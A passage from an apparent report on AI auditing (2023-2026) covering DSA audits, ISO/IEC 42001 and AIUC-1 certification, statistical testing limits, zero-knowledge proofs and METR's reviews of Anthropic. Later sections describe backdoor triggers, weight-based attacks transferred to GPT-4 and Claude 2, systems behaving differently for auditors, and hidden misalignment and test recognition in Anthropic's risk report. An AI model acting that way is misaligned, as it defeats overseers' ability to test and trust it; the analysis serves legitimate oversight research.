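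| Service | Audit | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Fined €550 million in July 2026 for failures in assessing and reducing them |
| TikTok | No conclusion on systemic risks or the advertising archive in 2024 | Preliminary finding that it had not properly assessed its addictive design; binding commitments on the archive |
| X | Negative on systemic risks in 2024, no conclusion in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over separate transparency duties |
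| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fined €200 million in 2026 for breaches similar to those of AliExpress |

The AliExpress fine is the largest under the Act so far. According to Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, the company had underestimated the number of illegal products on its site because it relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. An auditor with full access to data and staff could plausibly have caught this error. AliExpress told the Associated Press that the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect its investment in risk assessment and product safety (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

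According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the preliminary finding against TikTok concerns features that may encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is consistent with the good results for recommender systems in 2025, because a platform can explain its recommender clearly and offer an option without profiling while its product is still hard to stop using.

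A platform can also comply with the rules on advertising to minors while showing them other commercial content. The Act's definition of an advertisement covers content that someone pays the platform to promote, but not an influencer's hidden marketing. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok from outside and found that the platform still showed minors commercial content matched to their profiles. An auditor who checks only formal advertisements would not find this content.

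## 2023 to 2026: certificates for organisations and AI products

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certifier to check its management system. Certification is voluntary, unlike the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms, but customers may ask for it. Other schemes certify a single AI product or a person's skills.

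### What the organisation needs

Canadian experts proposed the standard in 2020. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and a process for assessing and treating risks. It has to audit itself, and senior managers must review the results. According to KPMG (2025), these arrangements also cover data quality, system performance and monitoring throughout an AI system's life.

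An annex to the standard lists controls, which are specific measures such as recording where training data came from. The organisation chooses which controls to adopt based on its risk assessment, and records what it included and left out, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. For example, if the company behind the CV-ranking program buys a finished model, it might leave out controls on collecting training data. The certifier checks whether the selection fits the risks. Two companies can therefore hold certificates to the same standard with different controls.

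The Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditor, tested a draft of the standard in 2023 at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, with EY as the certifier. The hardest task was finding out whether the bank knew about all its AI models, according to the council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). Staff outside the usual technical teams may build their own models, suppliers provide others, and ordinary business software often contains AI. New York City's agencies had the same trouble with their inventories. The participants were also unsure how to judge an organisation that manages its older AI well and its generative AI badly.

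### Two stages, then a three-year cycle

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, sets out the audit clause by clause. In stage 1, auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and sample records to check whether the organisation follows its policies and whether the management system works.

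Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking program has a policy of testing every new version for bias and releasing it only if the women's selection rate is at least 0.8 times the men's. In stage 1 the auditors read the policy. In stage 2 they look at ten releases, find that the provider skipped the test for three, and record a nonconformity. If they class it as major, the provider must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If they class it as minor, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Somebody who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

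Another provider might set its minimum at 0.6 and follow that policy perfectly. Auditors can question whether the policy deals with the risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio for them to cite.

The certifier returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years. These can be narrower than the first audit, but they always cover complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year a recertification audit examines the whole system again. If the organisation refuses these visits or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate.

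A client can withhold source code or raw data from the auditors as confidential. The certifier then has to decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and if it cannot, the audit does not go ahead. The certifier must confirm a certificate's status and scope to outsiders who ask, but it keeps its findings confidential unless the client agrees to release them.

The audit does not check legal compliance either. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

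### What Amazon's certificate covers

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services. Amazon Textract extracts text from scanned documents, and Amazon Transcribe turns speech into text. Amazon Q Business answers employees' questions from their company's documents, and Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. A year later AWS reported that it had completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings".

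That result concerns how AWS manages the four services, not how their models behave. Suppose Transcribe made twice as many mistakes with Scottish speakers as with other people. The auditors could ask whether AWS looks for such differences and what it does about them, but the certificate doesn't tell customers the error rate or set a limit on it. Nor is the certificate evidence that a chatbot a bank builds on Bedrock will give good advice about loans, because the bank chose the model and wrote its instructions. The certificate doesn't cover AI services outside the four.

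To prevent misunderstandings, the rules for certifiers require every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to include a note that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The holder also may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging.

Official statistics give little idea of how many organisations have a certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts certificates for 16 management standards, including 96,709 for information security, but not for ISO/IEC 42001.

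### Rules for the certifiers

In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). BSI (2025) welcomed the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells these certificates, so it benefits if customers avoid unaccredited rivals. But its concern is plausible, because hundreds of British firms offer to check AI and many of them also develop it.

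Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs a university-level education, four years' work in IT or data protection, a year's work related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of audit training. They must also have practised on other management-system audits. The audit team as a whole must cover everything in the audit's scope, but no single member has to know every kind of AI.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by academics, companies and certification specialists, warned that experts who understand both AI and certification were "too few and too far between". To lead an audit team under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor must normally have trained under somebody who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. As a concession to the shortage, experience of information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

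ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out those clients' internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, a certifier can point out a weakness but cannot recommend a specific solution. If a related firm has advised the client, waiting two years before certifying is a recognised safeguard. The auditors in New York had disagreed about how to separate advice from auditing. The ISO/IEC rules bind only accredited certifiers, so a firm without accreditation can still sell both advice and certificates.

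Like the EU's notified bodies, certifiers may lose business if they are strict, because the client chooses and pays them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to calculate the length of an audit by a set method and forbids them to shorten it, so they can't compete by offering shorter audits. But it's harder to regulate how closely auditors look during that time. Since the reports are confidential, customers cannot easily compare how strict certifiers are.

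### Certifying one program at a bank

In 2023, ATB Financial also let the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation, assess a single AI system under the institute's own certification scheme. The system, Next Best Conversation, suggests topics for the bank's staff to discuss with customers.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three steps. The institute first adapted its criteria to this use of AI by researching possible effects on people and consulting experts. The bank then answered the questions and supplied documents, while the company Fairly AI helped to test controls that needed special expertise. Finally, the institute scored the evidence and gave the program a provisional certificate. The pilot also tested the scheme itself, and the institute removed or changed about five of the scheme's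 roughly 100 questions.

Adapting the criteria makes the certificate more informative. An assessor can ask whether a program that recommends conversations steers customers towards products they do not need, a question that would make no sense for software that reads scanned forms. *AI Certification* (Cihon and colleagues, 2021) notes that the requirements of schemes for a specific niche tend to be more closely linked to their goals. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) recommends third-party certification of individual systems until legislation catches up, based on a pilot in the financial industry that appears to be this one.

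The result is hard to interpret. The institute's account gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how well the program did or what it would need for a full certificate. The institute had also helped the bank, one of its members, build its responsible-AI work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not have both helped the bank in this way and assessed it. According to the Standards Council of Canada, the institute did not coach the bank during the pilot, but it also had no formal auditor. The institute had called ATB an ideal candidate because it was so well prepared, which means other companies may find certification harder.

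### Ethics marks and European test schemes

IEEE, the international engineers' association, certifies both products and people under the name CertifAIEd. The product certificate covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE describes it as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation, so it partly concerns how an organisation works. Vienna was the first city to earn the CertifAIEd mark. The certificate for people certifies that the holder can apply IEEE's ethics criteria in their job, but it is not evidence about the systems they later build or assess.

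By November 2024 the scheme had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, according to Business Wire. That figure measures the scheme's capacity, not how many products have passed or whether those products treat people better than products without the mark.

Germany's national initiative, MISSION KI, is developing quality and testing standards for AI. It has drawn on a specification that has also been submitted to IEEE to become a standard. In Switzerland, researchers and a certification company are developing a scheme that covers AI systems from the first requirements through training and testing to daily operation. *AI Assessment in Practice* explains that they based it on 38 existing documents, including EU legislation and guidance from the European aviation safety agency. Reviewing these documents helps assessors find a suitable method, but it cannot determine what error rate is acceptable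 in a particular use.

### AIUC-1: a certificate that leads to insurance

An AI agent can send emails, issue refunds or change records without a person approving each step, so its mistakes can cost money immediately. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025, wants to insure companies against such losses. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC also planned to provide audits and certificates.

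Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC-1 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in its technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent invent facts, misuse its tools or obey an attacker. They repeat the tests at least every quarter, while the review of the company's procedures is annual. Quarterly tests are an advantage because a model can change several times between an ISO certifier's yearly visits.

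According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a company gets its certificate after fixing the gaps that the auditors and testers find. It also receives a full report with the test results. A customer who sees only the badge on a website does not learn how often the agent failed or which failures remain.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 certificate. The certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The number alone is weak evidence of security, because the tests could all be variations on a few known attacks and leave new kinds untested.

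AIUC has more roles than any certifier described so far. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Separate audit firms collect evidence about procedures and write the reports. Sensiba, one of these firms, lists five others, including BDO and Grant Thornton. AIUC earns more if more companies pass. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings.

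AIUC's founders reply that lax certificates would cost them money, since they would have to pay for the losses. This is a good argument, because few certifiers have a comparable stake, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears itself and on what the policy covers. An insurer has little financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody can claim, such as an agent giving thousands of people slightly worse service because of their accent.

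### Should AI auditing become a profession?

Financial auditors need recognised qualifications, while almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. In *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 practitioners and experts whether that should change. The interviews took place between November 2024 and February 2025, and the interviewees included auditors, people who test AI models, and people who write standards or train auditors.

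The interviewees agreed that auditors should help to establish whether an AI system and the claims about it can be trusted. They also agreed that the main skills are technical knowledge, law and risk management. One person rarely has all three, so most preferred teams of specialists. But the activities they called AI auditing varied so much that Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of core tasks. One interviewee estimated that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

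Many interviewees criticised ISO/IEC 42001. Its criteria often require a process to exist but leave the auditor to decide how good it has to be. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria with either very little or an enormous amount of work. Others were willing to accept an imperfect standard as a start.

Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification for auditors or accreditation for their firms. Clients cannot easily judge an auditor's competence, and a recognised qualification could help exclude people without the necessary skills and give newcomers a career path. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified auditors who break professional rules. Organisations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify auditors. The interviewees disagreed about who should do this, and many suggested their own organisation.

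Certificates for auditors also raised doubts. A client who cannot judge an auditor may not be able to judge the auditor's certificate either. Experienced auditors have little reason to get one, so holding one could even become a sign of inexperience. What auditors learn may soon be out of date, and someone with a general certificate may wrongly feel qualified to assess a hospital's software.

These findings concern voluntary certificates. The study barely discusses licensing, under which nobody could work as an AI auditor without permission. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a licence would keep incompetent auditors out of the market. It would also worsen the disadvantages of certification, because strict entry requirements could aggravate the shortage of auditors and favour large firms. One interviewee complained that the Digital Services Act had already left the Big Four accounting firms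 with most of its audit market. Legislators would also have to choose between rival views of the job, because there is so little agreement on what an AI auditor should know.

Groves and colleagues recommend a more flexible system, in which auditors earn separate certificates for different skills and kinds of AI. They also want governments to fund training and to support smaller companies that pay for audits.

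### Do certificates reduce harm?

In a small experiment during the pilot at ATB Financial, the bank completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire before and after it adopted the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Standards Council of Canada reported a "potential link" between certification and a better ability to identify and reduce risks.

The experiment covered one bank and had no comparison group. The questionnaire also awards points for taking precautions, which the standard requires, so a company could improve its score while its systems went on making the same mistakes. The Council suggests using this before-and-after method to try out other standards. Those trials would be more convincing if they used a measure such as the number of customers wrongly refused a loan.

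The purpose of the certificates is also unclear. The Schwartz Reisman Institute objected that early AI management standards specified how organisations should make decisions, but not whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit. It wanted governments to set the aims, because standards committees have no mandate to do so.

Some practitioners in *Going pro?* thought good management should reduce harm in theory, but that the link was weak when a company can comply with minimal effort. One interviewee said audited AI performs better. Even if it does, the reason may be that careful companies are more likely to pay for an audit. To find out whether audits themselves improve performance, researchers would need to follow similar companies with and without certificates and count their errors or complaints.

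The public may think it is better protected than it is. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

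## 2023 to 2026: what research shows about the limits of technical tests

A technical test can measure how often an AI program makes mistakes, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not do, but a test that finds no problems may establish much less than it seems to. Since 2023 researchers have examined what auditors can conclude from a test, how much access they need, and whether a company can prove a result without revealing its model.

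### How many cases are enough

Suppose a CV-ranking program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Even if the program treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one test in six. To plan a better test, the auditor first chooses a significance level, which is the risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Common choices are 5% and 80%. The auditor then needs about this many people in each group:

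n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives about 385 people per group. With 100 per group, the auditor would detect the difference about 30% of the time. Smaller differences require far larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 people per group, and an employer may never get that many applicants from a small ethnic minority.

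Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor has 3,000 trial conversations with a chatbot and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. At a rate just under 0.1%, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

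Auditors can save some of this work by letting the company do most of the scoring. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses methods in which the company scores every test case and the auditor re-scores a random selection. To distinguish results one percentage point apart, the test needs on the order of 10,000 fresh cases, but the auditor has to score only on the order of 100. A company would have to falsify many scores to shift the overall result, so random checks are likely to catch at least one.

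Couteau and colleagues also proved that help from the company generally cannot reduce the number of fresh cases needed, except when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Their methods can save a hospital's doctors hours of grading, but somebody still has to collect the patient records. Honest disagreement between graders also weakens the check. If the company's scores and the auditor's differ by 4 percentage points on average, a test designed to detect a 10-point gap has a margin of only 2 points, because the disagreement counts twice.

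### When test cases differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the auditor draws test cases independently from the same population of cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a chatbot never fails in English but gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions in Spanish, and a tenth of its users write in Spanish. If all 3,000 test questions are in English, the auditor sees no failures and concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The real rate is 0.5%, and another 30,000 English questions would not reveal it. The pymetrics models that passed before release and then showed adverse impact in use probably had this kind of problem.

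A developer who has seen the test cases can also tune a model to them. Couteau and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor collects the data after the developer has fixed the model, but they concede that fresh, independent samples are hard to get in practice. Generating artificial cases is cheaper, but the result then applies only to artificial cases.

Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that reusing the same data in later audits also makes the statistical results less reliable. Testing for many things at once has the same effect. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons on a system with no faults, at a 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

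### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence is weak, the verdict can depend on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur compare this with the burden of proof in law. Suppose a rule allows selection rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the auditor has only the 100 men and 100 women from the first example. The measured gap is 10 points, but the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one of more than 20 points. The program passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it does not, because the evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption.

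The presumption also gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as they can if they pass by default, or more if they fail by default. New York's law on hiring software calls for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur note that the phrase makes little sense for a program that is presumed fair and is fair, since a significance test can reject a presumption but not confirm it.

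### What each kind of access reveals

More test cases don't help with a question that the auditor's access cannot answer. Cen and Alur compare the evidence an auditor can get from different parts of a system:

| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are under-represented, and how carefully the company handled the data | How the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce very different models |
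| Training procedure | What the developers set the model to optimise | How the finished model behaves, because that also depends on the data and the starting weights |
| The model's structure, without its weights | What information the system uses and how its parts connect | How the finished model behaves |
| The finished model, as a black box | How this particular system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Why it responds that way, and what its developers intended |
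| The finished model with its weights | The same, plus its internal workings | What its developers intended and whether they worked carefully |

Facebook's news feed shows why the training procedure can matter. Around 2017, one of its formulas for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it, but would have had to test the finished feed to learn how it affected users.

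Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient because testers have to guess which of a system's countless possible inputs matter, and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search systematically. For an image classifier, the auditor calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the answer, shifts all the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeats until the classifier fails. Text is harder to adjust gradually, but several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed using the weights of openly available models.

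Access to the weights also lets an auditor train the model a little further to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. And it can provide better evidence that a fault is absent. For example, test conversations can reveal cases where a chatbot adapts its answers to please liberal or conservative users, but finding no such cases proves little. Finding no trace of a user's politics in the model's internal activity is stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading this activity are still imperfect.

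Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy had audited HireVue, rejected the criticism of black-box audits on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that she does not have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. In her view, an auditor should establish whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause and fix it. She argued that doing both jobs would create a conflict of interest, since the auditor could profit from finding faults to repair.

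Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different audits in mind. Records of real decisions are the best evidence of whether a hiring program has rejected too many black applicants, and access to the program's weights would add little. But no such records exist for a model that nobody has used yet, or for a dangerous failure that has not happened, and in those cases Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument. O'Neil's method also requires more access than an ordinary user has, because somebody has to hand over the records.

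### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies object that deeper access puts their models at risk. A competitor that obtained the weights could copy the product, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret. Some laws protect these interests. California's privacy act, for example, does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their risk assessments.

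Casper and colleagues think these risks are manageable. One safeguard is remote access, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the company runs them on the real one. The pymetrics auditors worked under a similar restriction, on a virtual machine that the company controlled. Weights could still leak, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct them from some of the results. Companies would therefore need a way to object to particular requests, and someone would have to settle the disputes.

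Auditors could also work at the company's premises with full access to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. On-site work costs more, and a company may find it harder to enforce confidentiality on visiting auditors than on its own staff. Financial auditors handle sensitive information under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which AI auditors could adopt. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies already face a comparable risk because they regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

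A technical alternative is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then issues a signed statement of which model ran which test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how outsiders could use this statement to confirm that nobody had changed the results. The added computing time is fairly modest. In older experiments with image classifiers, models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long to run. But everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model or allow a false result.

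### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either the company or a chip maker. The company publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company then runs the test and produces the proof, a file that lets an auditor confirm that the committed weights gave the stated result without learning anything else about them. If the result were false, the company could not in practice produce a file that passes the auditor's check.

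*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for cases such as a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from an approved model. A proof for a single output took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds for two very small models, the larger of which had about 7,800 parameters (weights). That is roughly 100,000 times as long as the few millionths of a second these models normally take to produce an answer. For an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, a proof took about 8 seconds.

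*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), presented in August, describes PANDA, a prototype that proves a stronger claim, that no small change to a particular input would change the model's answer. For networks with 2.9 million parameters that recognise handwritten digits, the proof took less than six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to check. An earlier system could handle only about 100 parameters. On the larger networks, producing a proof took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running the same robustness check without a proof. Zhong and colleagues ran these experiments without the layer that keeps the weights secret, which they expect to increase the time by only a small constant factor. Each proof covers just one input and its close variants, so a proof about one handwritten 7 does not apply to another.

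Language models are thousands of times larger. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described the computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) describes a scheme for language models in which a developer proves that its committed weights achieve a stated result on public test texts. Customers could check the proof without owning the developer's hardware.

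*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a company trained a model is much harder, because training takes far more computation and often involves random steps. It describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request proofs of other facts, such as whether the training data included a copyrighted work.

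Cryptography does not improve the test itself. A company could test its chatbot only on easy questions and still produce a valid proof that it passed. The proofs from both prototypes also apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A company or its system may also treat an auditor's queries differently from those of real users. Auditors can reduce this risk by drawing cases from real use and not announcing them in advance. For generated cases, Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the random choices from a public event that neither the auditor nor the company can control, such as a lottery draw. Auditors can also guard against this problem by using records of past decisions, if the company has not chosen which records to hand over.

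A commitment lets the auditor notice if the company switches models between two tests, but it does not show which model customers get. A company could keep proving facts about the approved model while running another one in its product, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing the gap with signed statements from trusted hardware in the live service, or with a tamper-evident log that ties every answer to the committed model. The first option again requires trusting the chip maker.

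Proving every answer would be too slow for a busy service, so a company might prove only a random sample. That makes monitoring practical, but it can miss violations. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions, uses an unapproved model for 1% of them, and must supply proofs for 100 that the auditor picks at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is a violation. Sampling also requires the lender to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

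### Parts that pass and systems that fail

Even a reliable test of a model can miss faults in the product built around it. Suppose a CV-ranking program has two parts. The first extracts employment dates from CVs and leaves the end date blank for an applicant's current job. The second ranks applicants and treats a blank end date as a sign of unemployment. Each part passes its own tests, but together they mark down every applicant who has a job.

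Aviation has long had audits for faults of this kind, which test the assembled system because the faults appear there. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for similar audits of AI. They began with 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and found 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together, how a system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. Healthcare was the most common field, with about a third of the documents.

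Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor. Davis and colleagues do not give an exact share, but say that nearly 75% of the audits were internal. They seem to have calculated that figure by subtracting the 25.9% of documents in which outside suppliers took part. A supplier is not an independent auditor, so the figure is only a rough guide. Fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification.

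These low shares don't describe the audits companies carry out today. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The database searches, run in November 2024, covered mainly academic work, so they would have missed many commercial audits. The finding on what the audits measured is more useful, because these documents had set out to look beyond the model. The most common subject was technical performance, in 69% of the documents, and many of them presented a model's accuracy as if it were the whole system's. Only six of the 58 checked whether the system's parts were compatible, and four checked who had the authority to overrule it.

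Testing parts separately still helps engineers locate faults, but a product can perform badly even when every part tests well. Someone also has to test the assembled system with realistic inputs and with the people who will use it, and retest it when any part changes. That is difficult for a company that builds on another developer's model, because the developer may change the model or withhold information about it. Fewer than 30% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, and those that did usually assessed the developer's model and the customer's application separately. Davis and colleagues want auditors to have access along the whole supply chain, as regulators already do under an international audit programme for medical devices.

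## 2023 to 2026: outside reviews of frontier developers

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could act on its own, for example by copying itself and acquiring money. No law required OpenAI to allow outside testing. The center's evaluation team later became METR, a separate non-profit that now reviews developers as well as their models.

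In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models before release. That November Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable. Legal duties followed in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026.

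Outside reviewers still get their deepest access through voluntary arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, checking a policy

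An outsider can test a frontier model, review the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable, or check whether the developer follows its own safety policy. METR has done all three at Anthropic.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, shortly before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, based partly on extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

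By September, METR (2026) relied even more on the company's own evidence. It based its review of the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

Someone reviewing a risk argument, like a referee of a scientific paper, judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed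 up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of such automation since the model's release.

A policy check judges a developer against its own published commitment. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. A developer can also change its threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report*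 (2026), the August document under review, includes an "updated threshold" for this risk. An auditor who checks only whether a company met its current policy would not assess whether the change was justified.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

The same August report contains a longer argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be able to do much harm unnoticed. Others are that known misalignment will cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. To support the claim about severe hidden misalignment, Anthropic cited experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training,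 the way it had trained these models, and its tests of their behavior. It also listed weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, was one of the reviewers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither and prompted only small changes.

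METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the training or safeguards had worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

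METR's reason will stop holding as models improve. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, a badly misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards would then have a 50% chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the chance of being able to cause a catastrophe rises to 30% in a more capable successor and the other figures stay the same, the risk is 1.5%, thirty times as high. A favorable review of the July models is therefore weak evidence about the next ones.

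The October review had little access, but nothing in it was redacted. For its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive private data from Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list in general terms what it had to leave out. Readers learned more about METR's conclusions than about the reasons for them, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

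### A British test reaches real people

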